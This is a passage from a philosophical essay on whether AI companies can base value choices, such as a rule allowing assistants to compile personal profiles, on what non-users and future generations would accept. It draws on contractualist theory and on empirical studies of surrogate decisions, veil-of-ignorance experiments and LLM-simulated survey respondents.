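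Layered rules look more promising. Pogge suggests spreading the powers of sovereignty over several levels instead of concentrating them in states, and a company could divide its rules similarly. Users would control style, countries would settle matters that stay mostly within their borders, and a common minimum would protect people from serious harm wherever they or the user lived. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, Marwala (2026), writing as head of the United Nations University, likewise wants shared principles with real local control, "not uniformity at all costs".

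Somebody would still have to interpret the common minimum. Human rights law protects privacy, but it does not settle whether an assistant may tell a stranger where someone went to school. Revealing this could be harmless in Ohio but dangerous for a person in another country. A company that asked only Americans would probably never learn of the danger, and if it asked only the other country's government, the government might deny that the danger existed.

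## Whether future people can accept or reject anything

Nobody can ask someone who will be born in 2050 what they would accept. The hypothetical standard seems to have its clearest advantage here, because imagined agreement needs no reply. But that advantage depends on who takes part in the imagined agreement, and some well-known versions leave future people out, while others include them under odd conditions.

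Suppose we change the example so that the company lets living people opt out of profiles, and all three living outsiders do. The six users still gain 5 each, and the three outsiders stay at 0. Only the person not yet born is worse off, losing 6.

### Why Rawls's parties would save nothing

The parties in Rawls's original position do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they all live at the same time. Arrhenius and Andersson explain in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* why this is a problem when the parties decide how much their generation should save for later ones. Nothing they decide can change how much earlier generations saved. If they inherit 100 and save 20, they have 80 left, and if they save nothing, they have 100. Each party wants as many primary goods as possible, so they have no reason to save and might well agree that nobody owes future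 generations anything.

They would treat the profile rule the same way, because none of them could turn out to be the unborn person. The worst place any of them could occupy is 0 with or without the rule, and six of the nine places are better with it. Maximin protected the unborn person only because that person had a place behind the veil.

Rawls's first repair, in *A Theory of Justice*, was to assume that each party also cares about somebody in the next generation, and that everyone in that generation has somebody who cares about them. The parties then have a reason to reject the profile rule, since the loser might be the person they care about.

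This concern reaches later generations only through a chain of parents who each care about their own children. A grandfather cares about his son, who cares about his own daughter, so the grandfather has a reason to leave his son enough to provide for her. Without this chain, the parties might enrich their children by using up what their grandchildren will need. The philosopher Jane English objected that Rawls himself had argued against assuming benevolence behind the veil, because the assumption is strong and complicates the theory. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls had added the motive only to get the answer he wanted.

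Arrhenius and Andersson also object to Rawls's first repair by comparing two bombs planted in a park. One kills several children today, and the other has a timer and kills several children generations later. Most people would condemn both acts for the same reasons. Under the repair, however, the children alive today matter because they are free and equal persons, while the later children matter only because their fate affects somebody the parties care about. This objection is especially awkward for Rawls because he later claimed to build his theory from convictions that people in a democracy already share.

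The American legal theorist Bruce Ackerman argues that citizens must justify their share of resources to one another in dialogue, and that the living must prepare to answer the claims the next generation will make when it grows up. This rule makes sense for a company whose users' children will one day be able to complain to it. But nobody alive today will have to answer a person born in 2200, so Ackerman's theory also needs a chain of generations to reach that person.

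Rawls later dropped the assumption about sympathy. In his second repair, the parties choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. To apply this to profiles, they ask whether they would want an earlier generation to have let insurers read their mothers' medical histories. Any of them might be the person who loses 6, so they reject the rule even without sympathy.

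The second repair is clearly better but still has gaps. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner points out that it runs into difficulty with the first generation, which had no predecessors, and with choices that determine how many people will live later. The first people to set values for widely used AI systems are in some ways a first generation, since they inherited no such systems.

### Beliefs borrowed from the present

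Even a contract that represents every generation has to start from somebody's ideas, and Rawls bases his list of primary goods on those of present-day democracies. Arrhenius and Andersson use the term *new assignment problem* for the question of whose beliefs should shape the contract. The problem also arises for foreigners, but researchers can visit them and ask what they believe, which is impossible with people who haven't been born.

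A list of primary goods drawn from public culture two hundred years ago would have been rather different from ours, and people will probably keep changing their minds. Rawls wanted his theory to be neutral between citizens' differing ideas of a good life. Arrhenius and Andersson argue that using our list to decide what future people need is not neutral between their ideas and ours. Designers today might rank medical privacy very high, but people in 2100 might regard it as a selfish obstacle to research, or they might consider even limited profiles an outrage.

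Rawls's defenders can reply that some ideals last, such as the idea that people are free and equal. Arrhenius and Andersson answer that people may reinterpret or abandon this ideal. They imagine Ada, who is born while her society is still a liberal democracy, and Bea, who is born after it has become authoritarian. If the theory covers only societies that share our ideals, we owe justice to Ada but not to Bea, although neither of them chose when to be born.

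Scanlon's version avoids the new assignment problem because "reasonable" is supposed to mean the same thing in every society. This helps only people who accept that the word has the same meaning everywhere, and the villagers with the genealogy already had grounds to dispute that.

Anyone who considers future people has to rely on present ideas of what will harm them, so it would be unreasonable to blame a company for doing so. But if Arrhenius and Andersson are right, a contract built from present beliefs can't establish that future people would accept a rule by their own standards. A company that uses such a contract is making an informed guess and should expect to correct it.

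### A daughter who exists because of the rule

So far, the unborn person has been somebody who will exist whatever the company decides. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that important decisions usually affect who will exist. Suppose one of the six users traces an old classmate through a profile the assistant compiled, marries her and has a daughter with her. Thirty years later, an insurer finds the mother's hereditary illness in the same profile and refuses to cover the daughter. If the assistant had refused to compile profiles, the couple would never have met again, and the classmate would have had a son with somebody else. The figures below represent how well each child's whole life goes.

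| Possible child | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter of the classmate and the user | 34 | Never exists |
| Son of the classmate and someone else | Never exists | 40 |

The gap of 6 remains, but nobody suffers it as a loss. The daughter can't complain that the rule made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived, and a life at 34 is well worth living. This is the *non-identity problem*. In a pairwise comparison of complaints, hers falls from 6 to 0, so the users' complaint of 5 is now stronger and the company may adopt the rule.

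The problem arises even when couples don't meet through a profile. A couple who go to bed an hour later will probably conceive a different child, and an assistant with a billion users changes how a great many couples spend their evenings. Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, agrees with Parfit that nearly all major decisions with distant effects help determine who will exist.

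The contract could include both possible children. The daughter would lose 34 if the company banned profiles, and the son would lose 40 if it allowed them, so the son would prevail. But the users' gains of 5 barely count next to a whole life. If the classmate would have had no children under a ban, the daughter's complaint of 34 against it would far outweigh the complaint of any living outsider who loses 6. By the same reasoning, possible people could reject almost any decision to have fewer children.

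Rawls thought that a meeting of everyone who might ever live would "stretch fantasy too far". A better reason to leave out merely possible people is that someone who never exists has not missed anything. Yet if only actual people count, the company's own choice determines which people those are. Whether its choice leads to the birth of the daughter or the son, the child who is born has no complaint.

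Scanlon's generic reasons suggest a reply, because they belong to positions rather than to particular individuals. The objection could come from the standpoint of the classmate's child, whoever that turns out to be. A child in that position is better off by 6 without the rule, so the complaint is again worth 6 and outweighs the users' 5. A veil of ignorance gives the same result if the parties know they will be the classmate's child but not which child that will be.

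This works fairly well when one child replaces another, though, oddly, the daughter may be glad the company ignored the objection made from her own position. It works much less well in what Parfit called *different number* cases, where the choice affects how many people will exist. If the classmate would otherwise have stayed childless, then without the rule nobody would occupy the standpoint, so it is unclear what 34 should be compared with.

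Another reply is that a type of life can be objectionable without any comparison with another child. Perhaps nobody should have to live with insurers reading their family's medical history, even if they had no alternative. But this reply can easily be taken too far. If a life with a hereditary illness were objectionable in itself, the mother would have wronged her daughter by having her. The objection therefore has to be to how other people treat the daughter, not to the kind of life she was born to.

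Emmelhainz goes further and denies that political wrongs need victims. Suppose someone aims a loaded gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun jams and the stranger never finds out. The attempt was wrong although it harmed nobody. But the stranger could have died, and would then have been much worse off. The daughter is not even a potential victim in this sense, because she could not have existed and done better without the rule.

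Emmelhainz argues more persuasively that a government acquires a duty to act legitimately by governing, and owes this duty to whoever turns out to live under its decisions. If it cancels a bus service, for example, it should consider the people who will live along the route, even if it doesn't know who they are. Emmelhainz concedes that this argument covers how a decision affects future people, but not how it determines which people will exist.

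A duty to respect rights would have similar scope. Suppose planting the time bomb delayed a passer-by, who as a result met a future spouse, and one of the children the bomb kills is their descendant. The child would surely still have a right not to be blown up. The daughter might likewise have a right to keep insurers away from her family's medical history, even though she is glad to be alive. This reply seems the most promising, but it depends on an argument that she has such a right, which the contract was supposed to supply.

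The non-identity problem is also much weaker once the daughter is born. On her first birthday, the company still has her mother's profile. Deleting it won't undo her existence, and keeping it will leave her worse off by 6, so she again has the complaint she had in the original example. The company can foresee this when it adopts the rule. It can therefore use the non-identity problem to excuse only the effects it won't be able to undo later, which are the ones it had most reason to worry about.

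### Rules left for others to enforce

The all-subjected principle gives people a claim to a say in a decision only if the decision binds them, and being affected by it is not enough. If the dead cannot bind anyone, our decisions will not bind future people who live after we die, so the principle gives them no claim to a say in what we decide now.

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman thinks the dead cannot enforce laws on later generations. Only people alive at the time can do that, and they can change any law they dislike. The philosopher Axel Gosseries similarly argues that a generation cannot enforce its rules on people who live after all its members are dead.

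Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead can act through intermediaries. On their account, an earlier generation subjects a later one to its laws when three things are true:

1. The earlier generation meant its laws to guide what later people do.
2. Later officials treat those laws as giving them reasons to act.
3. Those officials have the power to enforce them.

Workplaces have the same structure. If head office restricts toilet breaks and a line manager enforces the restriction, the staff are subject to both head office and the manager. By contrast, the man who introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s still affects how millions of people type, but they are not subject to him because he gave them no orders.

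Beckman's remaining point, about repeal, is that if every official stopped following an old law, the people who made it could do nothing about it. Magaña and González-Ricoy answer that line managers could also all refuse head office's orders, but we don't conclude that head office has no authority while they obey. They add that changing a legal system takes a lot of resources, so officials usually have an incentive to keep what they inherit. They hold that subjection comes in degrees, and that a constitution that is hard to amend subjects later people more than an ordinary law does.

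This seems right for constitutions, but the profile rule is more like the keyboard, because it leaves the daughter with a worse insurance record without requiring her to do anything. A different AI value choice could come closer to subjection. If a government required its officials to follow an assistant's judgement about who qualifies for a benefit, and later officials kept to that, claimants in 2060 might be subject to a choice made in 2026.

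AI might even keep today's choices in force without the help of later officials. Gosseries concedes that people could enforce their rules after death if they left behind intelligent time bombs that reacted to later events. He sets this aside as too far-fetched, but it is less so now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones, and that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Companies still replace their models often, so few of today's choices work this way. If one did, its critics in 2100 could not rely on officials having a change of mind.

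Even if future people are subjects, they can't exercise their say because they can't sign the agreements we make today, as MacKenzie (2013) observes in *Future Publics*.

### Learning to like the rule

Suppose the daughter turns thirty and doesn't mind what the insurer did. She has used an assistant since she was six, everyone she knows has a profile, and she suspects people who hide their medical history of cheating. If living under the rule gave her this attitude, her apparent acceptance doesn't show that a company that predicted it was right. Otherwise, the company could have justified almost any rule by keeping it in place for long enough.

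*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if an AI system counts as aligned whenever it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want. This shaping can happen without anyone intending it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat a model's answers as neutral information may unknowingly adopt values that came from its training and its developer's decisions. It also notes that AI advice can introduce people to options they would never have considered.

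Some experiments have measured AI's influence on people's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one from 2023 in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another, from 2024, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

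Tomašev and colleagues then use a mathematical model to ask what happens when everyone has a personal assistant and circumstances keep changing. People learn from their circumstances, while the assistant pulls them back towards its picture of what they used to value. In the simplest case, with one person and steady change, the person's values end up behind their circumstances by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

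Here *v* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how fast the person learns from them, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the person. The simulations use *w* = 0.05 and *α* = *λ* = 0.1 by default. At these values the assistant's pull doubles the lag. Raising *α* to 0.5 makes the lag six times what it would be without the pull.

People in the model stop using an assistant when its picture of them gets too far from their actual values. But in the steady case that distance is *v* / *λ*, which doesn't depend on *α*, so a stronger pull leaves people further behind without giving them any more reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. When they simulated a sudden large change in circumstances, people with weakly pulling assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly pulling ones remained behind and kept using them.

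These results follow largely from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. The model also treats whatever suits current circumstances as the right thing to value, so it doesn't distinguish moral progress from the erosion of human rights, as Tomašev and colleagues admit. Nobody in the model is born or dies, so it is of little help in understanding the daughter's case, since she had no earlier values for an assistant to preserve. But it gives a clear reason not to treat steady use of a product as acceptance of its values.

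Acceptance that follows a choice can still be well founded. Most people who grew up after women won the vote accept that women should have it, partly because they grew up with it, but they also have excellent reasons. The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power shouldn't count if that power produced the acceptance. His test would discount acceptance of women's suffrage along with acceptance of profiles if it were applied strictly to any influence.

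It may be more useful to ask whether the opposite choice would have been accepted just as widely. If 90% of people would approve of profiles after thirty years with them, and 90% would approve of a ban after thirty years without them, approval shows only that people get used to the rule they have. If only 40% would approve of the ban, approval of profiles is some evidence that allowing them is the better rule. Otherwise similar countries with opposite rules might give a rough idea of these figures.

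The reasons people give for changing their minds also help. Someone who drops a conspiracy theory after hearing the evidence against it can usually say why, while someone whose opinion drifted as an assistant finished their sentences may not have noticed the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also concludes that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused each change.

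This is harder when no new information is involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes that come from learning or reasoning from what they call genuine value change, where a person's values shift through drift, choice or transformation. After genuine value change, the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the daughter knows everything her mother knew about insurers but cares less about privacy, neither can point to a mistake the other has made.

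### Filters for suspect acceptance

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to judge an AI's influence on what people want. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0.

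Each of the eight criteria either permits bad influence or is too cautious. The table lists five of them and the further problem each has with people not yet born.

| Whose values judge the influence? | Problem for people alive now | Further problem for people not yet born |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values afterwards | Converted Bob approves of his conversion | They may know nothing else |
| The person's values beforehand | Prevents people from changing for the better | They have no values beforehand |
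| The values the person would have had without the AI | Gives up improvements that AI could bring | Without the AI, other people might exist |
| Values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick them | They cannot dispute the choice in time |
| Every set of values the person could come to hold | May permit only doing nothing | The range may be enormous |

The last criterion, which is closest to contractualism, lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. That protects Bob, since his present self would reject the conversion. It would also protect a future person who might come to hate profiles, even if that person might instead come to like them. But when different versions of a person disagree enough, the system cannot act, and doing nothing does not answer a question about abortion.

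*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests another filter. The more an AI system can influence what people want, the less we should rely on their choices alone, and the more we should require that they know about the influence, can contest it and endorse their choices on reflection. The company might tell the daughter how profiles became normal, let her live without one for a year and then ask her again. If she still approved, that would be better evidence than her earlier approval, though she would still be judging the rule by values she had acquired under it.

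The same proposal calls for measures of well-being that don't depend on people's preferences. These measures are probably the hardest to manipulate. If the daughter couldn't get insurance at a normal price, the company could record that as a harm even if she had learned to think it was fair.

### Keeping the choice open

If it is this hard to predict what future people would accept, it may matter more to leave them able to decide. Sjöstedt (2023), in *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?*, argues something similar about democracy. People who will reach voting age in our lifetimes can later give us their approval for having represented them, but people born after we are all dead never can. Sjöstedt therefore thinks we should protect their ability to govern themselves, much as we should respect another country's, rather than claim to represent them. Generations can share democracy the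 way two people share a car, by taking turns, provided that each hands it on in working order.

For the profile rule, this approach gives an answer without guessing the daughter's opinions. A company that bans profiles now can start compiling them in 2050 if people then want them, but one that allows them now may be unable to get them back from insurers by then, even if the rule expires, as Jefferson wanted laws to. Consent theorists should like this approach too, since people who inherit a choice they can still change will eventually be able to give or refuse actual acceptance.

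Keeping options open can also do permanent harm. Under a ban, a child may die of an illness that a doctor would have spotted in a profile, and nobody can reverse that in 2050. The company has to compare what each option would make irreversible, which again requires some guesswork about what future people will care about.

A choice can also remain formally reversible after everyone has lost the wish to reverse it. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that if an AI system is retrained on people's latest preferences after it has already shaped them, people may ask for more of the same. To keep a choice open in practice, a company would need to preserve the case against it as well as the means of undoing it. The company could publish the objections it rejected, keep older models available for comparison, and make sure people can live reasonably well without an assistant.

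Some protections should be hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues note that strong attachment to older values might guard against some catastrophic changes, although it also slows useful adaptation. If a company could drop a privacy rule whenever it liked, that flexibility would mainly benefit the company. It would be more sensible to let people delete their profiles easily and make that right difficult to abolish. People in 2100 might still resent the right as an obstacle, but they would have lost less than if their insurers already had the files.

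## How well imagined acceptance matches what people accept

Even a company that tries to keep its choices reversible has to guess what other people will mind. Contractualists think careful guesses include absent people in the decision. Critics suspect that they include only people as the theorist imagines them, who tend to agree with the theorist. The dispute depends partly on how well people can predict one another's answers, which researchers have measured in hospitals, laboratories and opinion polls.

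### A prediction and a judgement

If the company announces that non-users abroad would accept limited profiles, which leave out addresses and medical details, it is making a prediction. If it then writes to 1,000 of them and 700 say no, the prediction was wrong.

Suppose the company instead announces that they could not reasonably reject limited profiles. That is a moral judgement, and 700 refusals do not refute it, because Scanlon's test depends on how strong the objections are, not how many people object. The 700 may have refused because they believed a false rumour. Likewise, 999 acceptances would not prove the company right if the last person had a serious objection.

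The judgement still depends on facts about people's lives. The company may have assumed that outsiders lose only 1, without knowing that the police in one country can identify a critic from the names of their old school and employer. It could learn this from a survey. For a contractualist, it is therefore more useful to ask people "What would happen to you?" than "Do you accept this?"

*Substituted judgement*, the medical standard under which a relative decides as the patient would have, rests on a similar pair of claims. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes a claim about what the patient would have decided from the claim that the right choice is the one that matches it. Research can show that relatives get the first wrong, but it can't test the second. People usually defend the second by saying that matching the patient's decision respects the autonomy the patient used to have.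 A person not yet born has never had any autonomy, so we would need some other reason to give weight to even a perfect prediction of their wishes.

If a survey about a rule goes badly, a company can easily switch from claiming that people accept the rule to claiming that they would accept it if they were reasonable. To rule this out, the company has to say which claim it is making before it sees the answers.

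### Right 80% of the time

Suppose that 80 of 100 people abroad would accept limited profiles and 20 would object. A method that predicts acceptance for everyone is right about 80 people but misses every objector. A second method correctly identifies 10 objectors but misclassifies 15 accepters as objectors. It is right about 75 people, so it is less accurate overall, even though it is the only one of the two that identifies any objectors.

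A stroke study, one of two papers titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked a proxy close to each patient to guess the answer. The proxies were right 96% of the time, but guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, because only five patients refused the drug. The proxies correctly predicted one of those five refusals.

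How detailed a prediction of acceptance must be depends on the standard. If a majority is enough, the company needs only the overall share, such as 80%. Under a consent standard, it also needs to know who the other 20% are, because it has no rights against people who object. Under a contractualist standard, it needs to know their reasons, which the percentage doesn't provide, but not their names.

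### Husbands, wives and ventilators

Even relatives who have known someone for years often misjudge what that person would accept. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) systematically reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had discussed the subject beforehand.

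Simple statistical rules have predicted patients' treatment choices about as well as surrogates have. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, tested 401 older outpatients and the surrogates they had picked. The surrogates were no more accurate than a model that always predicted the most common choice. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, used an even simpler rule, which predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. As Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge, the rule fails to identify people who would want treatment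 even in a coma, so it has the same fault as the predictor that always gives the answer "accepts".

Results for dementia are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano et al., 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. Unlike the 2006 review, it reports several studies in which talking about the patient's wishes helped, so the kind of conversation may matter.

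People also overrate how well they know what others want. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the wish, between 35% and 81% got it right. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 wishes and got the general direction right on 8.6. Those who felt confident were more accurate, though less so than they supposed.

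Imagined acceptance differs from actual acceptance partly because people's own wishes influence what they imagine others would accept. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates want to follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey experiment with 1,466 people. They were more inclined to override a wish for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and a wish for comfort care if the patient did not. Respondents knew what the patient wanted, but some chose to follow their own idea of what was good for the patient.

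A company imagining what a stranger abroad would accept knows far less about that person than a spouse would, so there is little reason to expect it to predict an individual's choices better. It may do better with groups, because estimating how many people in a town want resuscitation is easier than knowing whether a particular person does. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates in the 2006 review were right 79% of the time about what patients wanted in their current health, but only 58% of the time about what they would want with dementia. Accuracy seems to fall as the situation becomes less familiar, which is discouraging for predictions about future people, since life in 2080 is less familiar than dementia.

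Even these scores overstate the method's accuracy. Nobody can ask a patient in a coma, so researchers checked each guess against what a healthy patient said, when both people were only imagining the illness.

Some bioethicists have proposed training AI systems on a patient's own messages and posts to make guesses about the patient's wishes more personal. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records reveal what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the system will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The profile rule raises a further difficulty, because the company would first have to profile a stranger to predict whether that person would mind being profiled.

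### Choosing a principle without knowing your field

Philosophers use a veil of ignorance to avoid guessing what particular individuals would accept. They ask what anyone would choose without knowing who they will be. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2,508 people in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four for a bonus of up to £1.50. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most versions participants believed they were human. Some fields had many trees and others few.

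Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either helping the worst-off members or collecting as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others found out afterwards.

Not knowing made people more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The odds were 9.3 times as high in the first study, 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in two much larger ones, and 4.5 times as high in the fourth. Odds 2.6 times as high would raise a share of 40% to about 63%. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which showed people the outcomes as charts but called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Gabriel and McKee (2023) write that the pattern appeared in all five studies in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a post announcing the results, but the paper does not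 support that claim in full.

The fifth study casts doubt on whether a veil reveals what people would accept regardless of the wording. A description that mentions the "most disadvantaged" may help people to think about fairness, or it may hint at the right answer. In the fourth study, participants favoured the disadvantaged even though they knew the others were bots, so they may have been responding partly to the words. Either way, a company that ran such an exercise could influence the results, because it would write the descriptions.

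Weidinger and colleagues also lifted the veil, giving participants a new field and asking whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had originally chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it gave it up, whether they had known their field (33% kept it) or not (29%).

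This comes closer than most experiments to comparing imagined and actual acceptance in the same person. The 66% is encouraging, but about a third of those people dropped a principle they had chosen impartially once it no longer benefited them. A contractualist can say that they were being selfish and that their first choice is the one that counts. That may be correct, but it is a moral judgement, not a prediction of what they accept. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence of this kind can inform the choice of principles but cannot settle it conclusively.

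For non-users, the studies suggest that people give outsiders more weight when they might turn out to be one themselves. But the assistant only added trees, so it could not leave anyone in the game worse off than they would be without it, whereas the profile rule does leave the four outsiders worse off. The participants in at least the first four studies all lived in the United Kingdom, so the results provide little evidence about foreigners, and Weidinger and colleagues call for research across cultures. None of the fields belonged to a future person. Researchers could add one by telling participants that they might turn out to be a person born in 2050, but they would still learn only what people alive now choose when they imagine being that person.

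### Speaking for the next group

Japanese researchers have gone further in asking people to imagine later generations. Their programme, *Future Design*, began in the early 2010s. Saijo (2025), *Future design*, written by its founder, reviews a decade of results. In the first experiment, groups of three stood for successive generations. According to *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021), an article from the RSA, a British learned society, the first group could take $36 or $27. Whenever a group took the larger amount, both of the next group's options shrank by $9. If the first three groups all did so, the fourth could get no more than $9.

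Seven of 25 groups (28%) took the smaller sum. When the researchers asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of future generations, the share rose to 60%.

The same method had no effect in Dhaka, where about 30% of groups took the sustainable option with or without an imaginary future person. The researchers then had all three members choose first as the next generation would want them to, and then as themselves. If the two choices differed, the members voted. More than 80% of groups then chose the sustainable option. Saijo takes such results as evidence that people can put later generations first and that the right procedure can activate this ability. A sceptic might add that the first method needs a local trial before anyone relies on it, since it doubled the result in one city and had no effect in Dhaka.

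These experiments measure how generous people are to the next group, not how accurately they imagine what it wants, because it obviously wanted more money. The profile rule is harder to judge because we don't know whether a child born in 2050 will care more about keeping a mother's illness private or about detecting it early. Imagining a future person doesn't settle this, since that person could argue strongly for either.

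People who seriously try to answer such questions sometimes find it uncomfortable. In *The future of ammonia use in 30 years*, five scientists who study nitrogen spoke as people living in the 2050s, and some struggled to tell stories that rested on arbitrary assumptions about an unpredictable future. Their discomfort seems justified. Hara, Naya and colleagues (2023) used the same method with residents and officials of Suita, a city in Osaka Prefecture, who met four times in 2019 to plan for 2050. The exercise may well have improved the plan, but nobody can check for decades whether the participants described what people in 2050 will want.

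### What a simulated respondent is worth

A company that finds foreigners expensive to reach may be tempted to ask a language model what they think. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how good the answers are. They gave 16 models a description of a population and a survey question, and had each model estimate the share of people choosing each answer. They then expressed its accuracy as a number of real people:

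r = V / G

Here *G* is the model's average squared error, and *V* is the average squared error from asking one random person. A model worth 20 people is as accurate, on average, as a random sample of that size.

Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, the models' predictions were about as accurate as polling between 6 and 23 people. On 250 newer poll questions, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, the best model was about as accurate as polling 49 people. The next table gives the best model's equivalent sample size for several older surveys. The last column converts it into a typical error for a question on which 80% of people say yes.

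| Survey programme | Worth of the best model, in people | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 79 | 4.5 |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 6.0 |
| Afrobarometer | 17 | 9.7 |
| Latinobarómetro | 17 | 9.7 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 13 | 11.1 |

The model is least accurate for the people the company is least likely to have asked. A tenth of the questions caused about half of the best model's squared error, so the averages hide some large mistakes. Combining several models helps little because they make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as asking 25 people, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right.

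Bang and colleagues also ran a test closer to AI value choices, in which models predicted which of four chatbot responses people would prefer. Predictions from each of twelve models were as informative as answers from between 5 and 14 people.

These numbers weaken the excuse that asking foreigners costs too much. If the best available simulation of opinion in an African country is as informative as a survey of about 17 people, a company can match it by interviewing 17 people chosen at random. It can also use both. When the two are combined properly, their sample sizes add, so 20 interviews and the simulation would be as informative as 37 interviews. Old polls can be even more informative. When pollsters had asked Americans the same question a few days or weeks earlier, the earlier result was as informative as a new survey of 286 people.

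Models are much more useful when they have real answers to work from. For subgroups of Americans, such as younger voters, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 27 group members, or 163 once the model had seen the result for the whole population. A company might therefore survey the whole population and have a model estimate how non-users differ. This is promising, but the test
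divided people by traits such as age and party. Nobody knows yet whether the method works for people who avoid AI, though researchers could find out by surveying some of them.

A model can also predict the overall share correctly and still misrepresent individuals. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) compared individuals' real answers to surveys such as the World Values Survey with simulated ones, and found that training on human feedback can make a model keep expressing certain viewpoints regardless of whom it is simulating. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which proposes a better way to generate survey answers, warns that simulated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. The company's rule is such a decision, and the person the company most needs to hear from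 may be in a minority.

There are no real answers from people born in 2100. A model could still generate a fluent description of their opinions, but it would be extrapolating from what earlier people had written.

### When the decider does the imagining

Most of those who guessed what others would accept had little to gain from their guesses. But Gabriel and McKee report that in the veil studies, participants who knew their own field were more likely to choose whichever principle benefited them. A company drafting a profile rule also knows its own position, so it may favor a rule that benefits it.

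The company doesn't have to lie to get the answer it wants. Suppose that 45% of people abroad would accept the rule, and that the company commissions five independent estimates, each honest and unbiased but typically about 8 points off. Each has roughly a 27% chance of showing a majority in favour, so there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the five will, and the company can publish only a favourable one.

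People who have had to speak for somebody else recognize this danger. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict a patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common worry was that the predictions would be biased against minorities or that somebody might use them to deny expensive care. Whoever pays for the care saves money if the software predicts that the patient would have wanted the cheaper treatment.

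As a safeguard, a privacy group in the country concerned could write the case against the profile rule. It would probably think of the police before an engineer in California did. Like a trustee, the group should not depend on the company for future work. But outsiders have their own priorities, and a privacy group may exaggerate how much people care about privacy. It is mainly useful for supplying reasons the company missed, while a survey is a better guide to how many people share them.

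Withholding information can help too. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on the veil of ignorance in deliberately hiding information that would bias people. A company could show a panel two or three versions of the rule without revealing which one it prefers or how much money each would make. This is fairly cheap, though the panel may guess which version a company that sells an assistant would prefer.

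Some experimental evidence supports publishing the reasons for a choice. Saijo describes a version of the generations game in Nepal in which 64% chose the sustainable option when their reasons stayed private, and 85% did when the researchers passed the reasons on to later generations. This shows that people choose the sustainable option more often when their successors will read their reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons are true. If the company also published the objections it had considered, a person abroad could notice that theirs was missing and raise it, so the company wouldn't have to rely on imagining it.

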